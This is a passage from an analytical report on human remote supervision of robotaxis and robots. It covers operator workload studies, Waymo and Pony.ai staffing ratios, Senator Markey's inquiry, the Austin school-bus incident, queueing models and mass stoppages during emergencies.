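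A questionnaire has the opposite weakness, because it captures only what people are aware of. A supervisor who fails to notice a stranded car has less to do and may report an easy shift. In the NASA simulation, the pilots' ratings of their own performance varied so little that the researchers could not use them in their model. Response times can also mislead, because a quick but wrong instruction is no safer than a slower, correct one. The Coventry participants who called for help too readily with three cars might have looked quick.

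Questionnaires about awareness are even harder to interpret. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people at Cranfield University to monitor either a simulated car or a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. Participants reported less awareness and a greater workload with the drone, whose hazards could come from above and below as well as the sides. In some trials, they wore a vest that vibrated on the side where a hazard was approaching. They reported better awareness with the vest than with the screens alone, even when they wore the vest with the screens switched off.

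The vest may have conveyed the direction of the hazard, the one thing participants needed, more clearly than four camera views could. But participants rated their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which such ratings followed people's confidence more closely than their actual knowledge. The alternative is to freeze the simulation and ask people what is happening, which tests what they know but interrupts them. Parts of the awareness questionnaire also overlap with the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, so some of the apparent link between higher workload and lower awareness may come from asking nearly the same thing twice.

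Missed events and wrong decisions should count most in judging whether one person can safely supervise nine machines, because supervision is meant to prevent them. Workload ratings are still useful as an early warning. If two people catch every problem in a half-hour test, the one who found it exhausting is less likely to catch every problem at the end of a shift.

### How looser supervision weakens what remains of it

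Moving a supervisor further from the work saves the company hours, but it can also reduce the supervisor's situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell point out that situation awareness can fall when people have too much to do, or when they have too little and become bored or complacent. Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler (2024), in *The work organization in teleoperated driving*, note that a remote operator may face both problems, being underloaded while monitoring and then overloaded when a car suddenly needs help.

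Some of the evidence comes from studies of drivers. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes an experiment in which people using automated driving travelled further before reacting to hazards than people who drove themselves. They were slower even with hazards they could anticipate, such as a car signalling a turn. George Nasser, who led the study, says that drivers pay less attention to the automation as they come to trust it. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) tests whether a conversational AI can keep such drivers alert.

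A remote supervisor who has lost track of a scene also has to build up a picture of it before acting. Cummings and Mitchell could not separate this time from the rest of the interaction, so its length is uncertain. The Coventry average of 13 seconds for a response gives some idea, though in that experiment another operator would still have had to take over afterwards. A stopped car can usually wait 13 seconds, but a car travelling at 30 miles per hour would cover about 175 metres in that time. An earlier analysis by Cummings and others, cited by Colley and colleagues, concluded that taking over a fast car remotely within seconds would be unsafe. That leaves remote takeover for cars that are moving at less than about 10 miles per hour or have already pulled over.

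Some remote drivers dispute that the work leaves them disengaged. *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, by Hardin, Salvini and colleagues, reports a survey of 16 professional remote drivers and interviews with four. Asked about feeling disengaged, one replied, "We don't have that sensation. Ever", and others agreed. Of those surveyed, 69 percent found remote driving more stressful than sitting in the car as a safety driver, and none found it less stressful. However, these drivers were kept busy steering one car continuously, so their experience is weak evidence about someone who watches ten cars that rarely need anything. One driver also could not imagine wanting to swap with a colleague during a drive, because getting oriented takes time, which supports the point about arriving late.

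The experiments also don't show how much boredom contributes. In Cummings and Mitchell's sessions, unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting when there was little to replan and 72 percent when there was a lot, which suggests overload more than boredom. In Coventry, the people with the fewest cars intervened too much. But both experiments kept people busy with frequent events, and neither ran sessions longer than half an hour, so they could hardly have detected the inattention that sets in after three quiet hours. Attention probably does decline, but these studies can't show by how much on an ordinary night shift.

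### What simulators and students cannot show

Most participants in this research had never done the job. Participants in the experiment by Colley and colleagues were 24 on average, and none had experience of remote control. Wang and colleagues recruited postgraduates and research staff. Even *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), which tested remote driving with full-size vehicles outdoors, relied mainly on university students, who each spent about 45 minutes on the experiment.

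The results may underestimate how many vehicles trained staff can manage, because the students tested had practised for only a few minutes. One professional told Hardin and colleagues that it took six to eight weeks of training to feel completely comfortable, and another said full adjustment took up to six months. Trained staff also know the streets, which the drivers considered essential for concentrating on the driving.

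Other features of the experiments make the results too optimistic. Participants were fresh, knew that something would soon go wrong, and could not hurt anyone. Colley and colleagues describe their findings as a best case and deliberately left out delays in the video connection. Hardin and colleagues cite research in which workload rose sharply once the total delay exceeded 150 milliseconds. The professionals they surveyed usually worked six to eight hours a day, although most never drove for more than two hours at a time. Interviewees described headaches, eye strain and physical exhaustion.

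The rarity of problems is the hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment. Researchers need many events to get a usable result, so they make problems happen every few minutes, which keeps participants alert for the next one. On the road, an operator might wait all day for the one problem that matters. Only observation of real shifts, or very long and expensive simulations, can show how well people respond after hours without a problem.

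### What an approval would have to test

A person can reasonably spend less time on a machine that needs less help. Suppose better software lets the delivery robots run for 99 minutes instead of nine. If each problem still takes a minute, the fan-out rises from 10 to 100. The company could keep ten robots per person, who would then get a call about every ten minutes instead of every minute and might stop paying attention in between. Or it could assign 100 robots to each person. Calls would again come every minute, but each would concern a robot that the person had not looked at for 99 minutes. If the person needed time to understand the robot's situation, and this raised the interaction time from one minute to three, the fan-out would drop from 100 to 34.

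The robots' record would look equally good in all these cases, because it measures how often they need help and not how good that help is. Grabbe and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often the help would be wrong. Lacking data on remote operators, they use older estimates of human error, which suggest that a person choosing between possible paths for a vehicle would choose wrongly between 1 and 30 percent of the time. If a car asks for such a decision once every 100 hours, it would get a wrong one every 10,000 hours at the lower rate and about every 330 hours at the higher.

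A regulator that approves a number of machines per person based only on the machines' reliability has not tested whether one person can supervise that many. Likewise, a company that moves from five cars per operator to ten after a good year only has evidence of how its operators perform with five.

A performance trigger could cover the other half if the company tested its staff at the number of machines per person it wants to use. It could insert simulated problems into ordinary shifts, including quiet ones and the last hour of long ones, and record how many the operators missed, how long they took and how often they chose wrongly. Some should be problems the machine does not report, since the Coventry participants followed the car's message more than nine times out of ten. By the rule of three, 100 such problems without a miss would show that operators probably miss no more than 3 percent.

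The result would apply only to the display, training and rate of calls used in the test. A software update that halved the number of calls would improve the machine's record, but it would also change the operator's job, so the company would need to retest its staff before giving each of them more machines.

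## What do the disclosed robotaxi staffing figures show?

Robotaxi companies decide how many vehicles each remote worker supports, and most keep the number private. Waymo and its Chinese competitor Pony.ai have disclosed the most. Their figures suggest that nobody is helping most of their cars at any given moment. The figures do not include how often the cars need help, how long they wait for it, or how often the help is wrong.

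### What Waymo and Pony.ai have disclosed

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reported that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time. Waymo then had 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week.

Pony.ai has directly disclosed how many vehicles it has per remote assistant. In its *First Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), the chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, said the company had one assistant for every 20 vehicles, compared with one for every three a year earlier. The chief executive, James Peng, gave the figure as "up to 20", which could describe the best case rather than the usual one. In the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), Lou said the company was on track to reach 30 vehicles per assistant by the end of the year.

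Pony.ai's later statements are vaguer. In March 2026, during the *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Lou credited the company's safety record with making remote assistance more efficient, but did not say whether the company had reached 30. In the *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), he said that the ratio of vehicles to staff had "improved significantly". The fleet grew from more than 900 vehicles in late 2025 to 2,768 at the end of September 2026, according to Pony.ai's unaudited third-quarter results (2026).

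| Company and date | Vehicles per remote worker | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, early 2024 | 3 | Type of vehicle count not stated | *First Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* |
| Pony.ai, early 2025 | 20, or "up to 20" | Type of vehicle count not stated | *First Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* |
| Pony.ai, end of 2025 | 30 (a target) | Type of vehicle count not stated | *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* |
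| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 (calculated) | Whole fleet, staff on duty | *Advice, not control* |

Pony.ai's executives also described the job differently. Peng said that one assistant can "effectively monitor 20 vehicles", while Lou said that assistants respond to requests and offer suggestions. Monitoring 20 cars would be much harder than responding to their requests, and 20 is far more than the five to seven that people monitored best in the Coventry experiment.

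Lou credited better software for the increase from three to 20. Staff no longer had to inspect the cabin, confirm that passengers had got in or out, or help the cars interpret a traffic officer's gestures. Only the last task concerns driving, so part of the improvement came from automating routine checks.

A change in the rules may also have contributed. The newsletter The AV Market Strategist, in a passage reproduced by the website Human Progress, reports that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles because of concerns about road safety and taxi drivers' jobs. It reports that they have since loosened the requirement. This is weak evidence, because the newsletter does not name the regulation or give the date of the change. But Pony.ai's ratio in early 2024 matches the reported limit exactly. If the company employed that many operators because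 the law required it, its cars may already have been able to manage with fewer. The newsletter also does not explain whether regulators relaxed the rule on a set date, after a certain amount of driving, or because of good results.

### Working through Waymo's figure

Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 agents gives about 43 vehicles per agent. The 3,000 includes the whole fleet, even cars that are charging, being cleaned or waiting for repairs, which rarely need advice about traffic.

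Waymo's mileage gives a rough estimate of how many cars are on the road. A week has 168 hours, so four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour. About 950 cars must be driving at any moment if they average 25 miles per hour, or about 1,600 if they average 15. Each agent then supports between 14 and 23 moving cars.

The estimate assumes that the cars drive equally far in every hour of the week and that 70 agents are always on duty. Neither is likely to be exactly true. If 50% more cars were driving on a busy evening with the same staff, each agent would support between 20 and 34 cars. The average speeds, which must include time spent at traffic lights, are also assumed. The estimate excludes cars parked between rides, though they may still need help.

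A third way of counting includes staff who are off duty. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, or about 294 people working 40 hours each.

| What is counted | Vehicles | Remote staff | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, staff on duty | 3,000 | 70 | 43 |
| Moving vehicles at 15 mph, staff on duty | 1,600 | 70 | 23 |
| Moving vehicles at 25 mph, staff on duty | 950 | 70 | 14 |
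| Whole fleet, all remote staff | 3,000 | 294 | 10 |

All four rows describe the same company in the same week. The AV Market Strategist compares Waymo's 43 with Pony.ai's 20 and concludes that Waymo is far ahead. That would be right if Pony.ai also counted its whole fleet, but the two companies could be roughly equal if it counted only cars in service.

The 70 agents also do different jobs. In Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), Ryan McNamara, the company's head of operations, describes tasks that range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. An Event Response Team deals with crashes, the police and towing. For example, after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Waymo counts this team among the 70 but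 does not give its size. The whole team works in the United States, as do about half of all remote staff, so it has at most about 35 members, and from about 35 to nearly 70 agents could be handling ordinary requests.

Despite these uncertainties, the figures show that most of the cars must be driving without anyone's help at any given moment, contrary to the popular suspicion that remote workers secretly drive them. Even if all 70 agents were each helping a different car at once, they could attend to only 4 to 7 percent of the 950 to 1,600 cars on the road.

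The February ratio is already out of date. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October. With 70 agents still on duty, that would be 57 to 64 vehicles per agent, but Waymo may well have hired more agents. The fleet size is an estimate because Waymo keeps exact numbers private, according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

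### Senator Markey's questions

Waymo published its staffing figure in response to an inquiry by Senator Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026, he sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Waymo, five other self-driving car companies (May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox) and the self-driving truck company Aurora. His office published its findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

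All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Markey had asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which a person's input changed the vehicle's plan. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency "varies". Waymo called the numbers trade secrets that would help its competitors. It also withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, although the same letter gives the number of agents and its fleet size.

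May Mobility's objection has more merit. It argued that companies measure these things differently, so their numbers are not comparable and could mislead. One company might count every question a car sends, while another counts only those that a person answers. The difference could be large, because Waymo says its cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests before an agent replies. But this is a reason for regulators to set a common definition, and does not justify withholding the numbers permanently.

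Motional came closest to giving data. In 2022, about 90 percent of its remote interactions helped a car get past an unusual stationary obstacle, and by 2026 only about 6 percent did. This suggests its software now handles such obstacles much better. But without the total number of interactions, outsiders cannot tell whether its cars need less help overall.

The companies disclosed more about where their staff work and how long signals take to travel:

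| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Texas, Pennsylvania | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 (500 at worst) | Michigan | No |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | Nevada | No |
| Nuro | 200 | United States | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | No, but some can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph |
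| Zoox | 333 at worst | United States | No |

Tesla's answer is the most important exception. Its staff can take direct control of a car moving at 2 miles per hour or less and then drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla describes this as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. This is still remote driving by any usual definition, so a staffing ratio from Tesla would not describe the same job as one from Aurora, whose staff cannot control the truck at all.

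Waymo has a more limited tool. If a car has stopped in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo told Markey that nobody had ever used this outside training.

Waymo was the only company with remote staff overseas, and the only one where a large share of remote staff had no US driving licence. Its agents in the Philippines hold local licences and learn the road rules of the places where the cars drive. Markey's office considers this inadequate because foreign licence tests do not cover US law. Republican Representative Buddy Carter also asked the US Department of Transportation to investigate Waymo's overseas staff, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

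Markey's office also treats the differences in signal delay as a serious risk, but its evidence mostly concerns remote driving. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. A Waymo car typically waits a few seconds for an answer, mostly while an agent looks at the scene and responds, so an extra tenth of a second from the Philippines adds little to that wait. Delay matters much more when a person is steering remotely, but Tesla, the company that allows this, gave no figure for its delay.

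The inquiry's strongest finding is that intervention rates are missing. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies' practices. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, so each company sets its own.

### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, three weeks before he wrote to them shows a limit to that protection. The NTSB describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

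On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The car stopped first. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus, and the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

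After another vehicle had passed, an agent in Michigan answered "No". The car drove on past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind the car followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had contributed. The agent worked in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain the mistake. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and it has not yet determined the cause. The agent may have misread the picture, had an unhelpful view or answered too quickly.

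The car's failure to reject the answer is easier to explain. Waymo's software checks a suggested path against sensor data, so it can reject a path that would hit a cyclist. In Austin, the software had requested help with the very thing it was uncertain about, so it had no better information with which to correct the reply. This check works when the car has better information than the agent, but cars often request help because they lack it.

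The cars had problems as well as the agent. Texas officials had already reported at least 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles in December to update their software. In January, the car stopped and requested human input, as a cautious system should, but the human check failed.

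Waymo has not disclosed how many questions about school buses its agents answer, so one wrong answer does not give an error rate. The agents would be very reliable if they got one wrong out of 100,000, but not if they got one wrong out of 20.

### Is giving advice a form of driving?

Waymo maintains that its agents advise the cars and do not drive them. The agents do not watch the cars. They answer a question, return to a general pool and take the next request, often from a different vehicle. While a car waits for an answer, it continues to control its own steering and braking, and it can reject the answer. In 2025, Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit whether the agents' work met an industry definition of remote assistance, and Waymo reports that it did.

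Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, disputes what this distinction proves. He wrote *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* in response to a Senate hearing on 4 February, before Waymo wrote to Markey. At the hearing, Waymo said that the vehicle is always "in charge" of driving. Koopman replies that being in charge of a task is different from performing all of it. He argues that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving, and cites a reported Waymo mishap that involved this.

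Waymo also called an agent's answer "just one additional input". Koopman points out that a modern accelerator pedal is just one of several inputs to a computer, yet the person pressing it is a driver. He suggests that for the few tens of seconds a request lasts, Waymo's cars arguably drop from Level 4 automation, in which the car drives itself within set limits, to Level 2, in which a person must supervise it.

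The comparison with Level 2 seems too strong. A Level 2 driver must watch the road and be ready to brake, whereas Waymo's agent cannot brake and the car remains responsible for avoiding a collision. Under Shi and colleagues' proposed test, the answer about the school bus was assistance, because the software used it to decide what to do and then drove the car itself. The accelerator comparison also leaves out the fact that a driver can press the pedal without a request from the car.

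But Koopman is right that deciding whether to call remote assistants drivers doesn't resolve the safety question. The agent in Austin never touched the controls, yet the car passed a stopped school bus because of the agent's answer. Koopman argues that regulators should judge whether the car and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. He also wants clear rules on the assistants' qualifications, licences and legal accountability, which matter whatever the law calls them.

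Miller (2026), in *Waymo’s Remote Assistance Isn’t Scandalous*, objects to critics treating Waymo's testimony about its remote staff as a shameful admission, and calls for more open discussion of how humans and automated vehicles work together. This is compatible with Koopman's main point, since regulators can only judge that partnership if companies disclose how both the remote staff and the vehicles perform.

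### Why the ratio cannot measure performance alone

Pony.ai treats its ratio as a sign of progress. Its chief financial officer, Leo Wang, told the investor news site Longport that counting the miles between human interventions no longer makes sense once nobody is at the wheel. He argued that the size of the operation and the remote assistance ratio matter more.

The ratio of vehicles to agents matters for costs, and better software makes a higher ratio possible, but a company can also raise it by cutting staff. If Waymo halved the number of agents on duty, its ratio would rise from 43 to 86 vehicles per agent with no change in the cars.

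Whether this would be dangerous depends on the number of requests, which Waymo does not publish. For each agent on duty, its cars together cover about 340 miles every hour. If each answer takes 30 seconds, an agent who is busy 70 percent of the time gives 84 answers an hour, or one for every four miles of driving, while an agent who is busy 5 percent of the time gives six, or one for every 57 miles.

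The ratio is 43 in both cases. In the quieter case, Waymo could halve its staff and the remaining agents would be busy 10 percent of the time. In the busier case, the same cut would leave the remaining agents with 40 percent more work than they could do, so cars would wait longer and longer for answers. An average can also hide the hours when many cars request help at once.

Working conditions differ too. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's do less than seven hours of active work a day and take a ten-minute break every 75 minutes. Even if both companies reported 20 vehicles per person, their staff would probably not be equally alert at the end of the day. A company could also improve its ratio by moving tasks from remote agents to roadside crews, without reducing the human work its cars require.

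A high ratio of cars to staff may be a bad sign, since cars that send too few requests for help also need fewer staff. The ratio describes how much oversight a company has already withdrawn, so using it to justify withdrawing more would be circular.

Insurance costs are slightly better evidence, because an outside party sets them. Pony.ai reports that insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a driver, down from about 50 percent in 2025. But premiums reflect claims, and those claims, like Waymo's crash record, come from cars that had remote assistance.

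### What companies would have to publish with it

A staffing ratio would be much more informative if companies also published:

- which vehicles they count (the whole fleet, those in service or those carrying passengers), both on average and at the busiest hour
- which staff they count, what each group does and how long their shifts are
- the number of requests per 1,000 miles, the share that a person answered, and the share of answers that changed what the vehicle did
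- the time from request to answer, including the slowest 1 percent
- the share of answers that were wrong, and how the company checked
- problems that the vehicle did not report but that passengers, police or later reviews revealed
- any power that staff have to move a vehicle, and how often they used it

Robotaxi companies already collect data on the workload and performance of their remote staff. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing, and measures how accurate its agents are and how long they take. Motional records how long its staff need to connect to a car and resolve a request. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time, and can take robotaxis out of service if the staff have too much to do.

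Confidentiality is a stronger reason not to publish these figures than to withhold them from a regulator. Waymo told Markey that it would not put them in a letter that might become public without legal protection. A regulator could collect the detailed records privately, apply the same definitions to every company and publish only the main rates. It could also compare the months before and after a company assigned more cars to each agent to see whether the agents' answers had become slower or less accurate.

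## What happens when many vehicles need help at once?

The staffing figures that robotaxi companies disclose are for ordinary operation, when requests for help are spread over the day because they have unrelated causes, such as a blocked lane or a traffic cone that a car cannot interpret. But a power cut, network failure or software fault can give hundreds of cars the same problem within minutes. The average number of requests is then almost useless for predicting how long a car will wait for help.

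### An ordinary hour and a surge

Companies do not publish how often their cars request help, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a company has 1,000 vehicles in service, each vehicle sends one request every two hours, and an agent spends one minute on each request. The agents receive 500 requests an hour, or 500 minutes of work, so about eight of them are busy on average. The company needs more than eight agents because even unrelated requests sometimes arrive close together.

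Call centres usually calculate these waits with a formula called Erlang C, which dates from 1917. If m agents are on duty and the work would keep a of them busy on average, the chance that a request has to wait is

P(wait) = Q ÷ (S + Q)

Q = (aᵐ ÷ m!) × m ÷ (m − a)

S = 1 + a + a² ÷ 2! + … + aᵐ⁻¹ ÷ (m − 1)!

The average wait across all requests is P(wait) ÷ (μ × (m − a)), where μ is the number of requests one agent can answer per minute. In the example, a is 8.33 and μ is 1. With nine agents, 76 percent of requests have to wait, and the average wait across all requests is more than a minute. With 14 agents, only 5 percent have to wait, and those requests wait about 11 seconds on average.

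Now suppose a power cut makes all 1,000 cars request help at once. The 14 agents can answer 14 requests a minute, so they need about 71 minutes to answer all the requests, and the average car waits about 35 minutes. The company would need 200 agents to answer every car within five minutes.

Erlang C cannot predict this, because it assumes that requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate, and that there are more agents than the average work requires. A shared cause makes requests arrive together, and if it lasts, it can create more work than the agents can finish. A car that gets past one dark traffic light soon meets another. If each car needed help again after ten minutes of driving, the 14 agents would never catch up, and each car would repeatedly drive for ten minutes and then wait for about an hour.

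Larger fleets can be more exposed to this problem. Random surges in requests average out in a large fleet, so each agent can support more cars in ordinary operation. But that leaves fewer agents per car when every car needs help.

| Illustrative fleet | 1,000 vehicles | 10,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Agents busy on average | 8 | 83 |
| Agents needed so that about 5 percent of requests wait | 14 | 100 |
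| Vehicles per agent on duty | 71 | 100 |
| Time to answer every car if all ask at once | 71 minutes | 100 minutes |

### What staffing research has modelled

In *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2020) used the Erlang C queueing formula to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself. He assumed that each vehicle would need help once every 397 hours, based on Waymo's 2018 disengagements. If each request took five minutes, about 19,000 operators working in shifts could serve the whole country.

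Goodall found that, in this model, tightening the target failure rate from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁹ per hour required only 6.3 percent more operators. Such a small increase is plausible for millions of independent requests, because their total hardly varies from minute to minute, but not for requests with a common cause.

Goodall also modelled a sudden emergency, based on the attacks of 11 September 2001, by adding a million vehicles to the busiest hour. During the night shift, 57 percent of requests had to wait, but only for about eight seconds on average. Goodall assumed that each vehicle would still request help at its usual rate, so the operators' work rose by only about 6 percent. His figures imply that just under 4,000 operators would be on duty that night. If the emergency also made each of the million added vehicles request five minutes of help at once, those operators would need about 21 hours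 to answer all the requests.

Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied requests that arrive in batches. They had in mind a car that, when it needs help, simulates many possible futures and sends each one to a different operator, so a single car can create hundreds of tasks at once. They found that the number of operators needed grows more slowly than the rate at which batches arrive, but in exact proportion to the size of the batches. A manager who treats batches as a higher rate of single requests will always hire too few people.

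Daw and colleagues study batches of requests that each come from one car, whereas a power cut produces one request from each of many cars. They suggest, though, that rapid bursts of requests may behave much like batches. If so, a company that doubles the number of cars exposed to the same failure needs about twice as many agents to answer requests just as fast.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for a response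 and added to the congestion.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, Waymo (2026) wrote that some signals had failed by noon but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., it started recalling some cars to their depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park its cars or recall them faster.

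Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, including stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic jams. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve it. That percentage doesn't measure how much harm the stops did, because a car that blocked a street for half an hour and then drove away counts as a success.

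In *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), city officials identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a third was in the way at the substation fire. The third incident happened at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so slow answers from remote agents probably do not explain every incident.

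The power cut also overwhelmed Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Suspending service stops new trips but doesn't clear cars that are already stuck, and most reports of blocked streets came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

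Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller power cuts. They became a bottleneck as the fleet grew. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith suggests that poor sorting and assignment of requests may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, in which case agents have to help the cars in the right order.

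Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. It can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first and had given its hotline staff more training, according to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority. It again withheld its ratio of remote operators to vehicles and declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

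### Mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later blamed a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters (2026) cited a traffic police officer who said at least 100 vehicles were affected. Gioino (2026) reports that some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours.

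Police were still investigating the cause the next day, and early reports do not establish whether Baidu's remote staff could have restarted the cars. The incident shows that many cars can fail at once, but not whether more remote staff would have helped.

Waymo had another mass stoppage in San Francisco on 4 July. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. Waymo's changes after the December power cut mainly concerned dark traffic lights, but the common cause this time was a crowd. Cars stuck in the same jam can also run down their batteries at about the same time, and remote advice cannot recharge them.

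San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie responded by asking California for statewide standards on how automated vehicles operate during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports a proposal for federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders.

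### Can the cars manage without help?

A company could reasonably reply that it should make its cars need less help in an emergency instead of hiring more agents. In the example, it would need 200 agents to answer every car within five minutes, and nearly all of them would be idle on a normal day. If the cars could cross dark intersections or park safely by themselves, 14 agents might be enough. Waymo's 7,000 crossings suggest that its cars could already handle most dark signals, although an agent presumably confirmed some of these crossings first.

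Cars must also handle problems on their own when the network fails, because hiring more agents doesn't help a car that can't reach them. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the December power cut disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights.

But stopping is safe only in the right place. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, has not reached a safe fallback. He suggests that such a system may not qualify as Level 4, because it still depends on a person to get it out of trouble. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that online videos appeared to show that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped robotaxis from behind.

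Driving on without confirmation also has risks. During the December power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, so a car that treated every dark signal as a four-way stop could have disobeyed an officer. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because they had trouble with manually controlled intersections. The confirmation requests that caused the backlog may also have prevented some mistakes. If Waymo makes its cars ask less often, it needs evidence that they decide correctly on their own.

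### Peak demand as a separate condition

A calendar trigger would not have revealed this problem in San Francisco, where the CPUC had approved Waymo's paid driverless service in August 2023, more than two years before the power cut. An exposure trigger would not have revealed it either, because millions of ordinary miles include very few large power cuts.

A performance trigger based on crash rates or average response times would also have missed it. Waymo says that its agents usually answer promptly, and the smaller power cuts had caused no backlog. The one warning would not have appeared in a crash record. During an emergency in June 2025, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response, according to SFMTA.

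Waiting for more emergencies would be a slow way to gather evidence. A power cut that affects hundreds of cars counts as only one test of the company's response, because the cars' outcomes aren't independent. Even after ten such events without trouble, the chance of failure in the next could still be as high as 26 percent, by the calculation behind the rule of three, which uses 95 percent confidence.

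A company that wants to reduce its remote staff should therefore have to pass a test of peak demand, regardless of how long it has operated or how good its average record is. San Francisco's agencies have asked regulators for a similar requirement. They want companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them with public agencies in tabletop and, where requested, on-road exercises, and update them when the fleet or service area grows. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, whose drone experiment measured how long machines wait for a supervisor, also said the power cut showed a need to regulate remote assistance.

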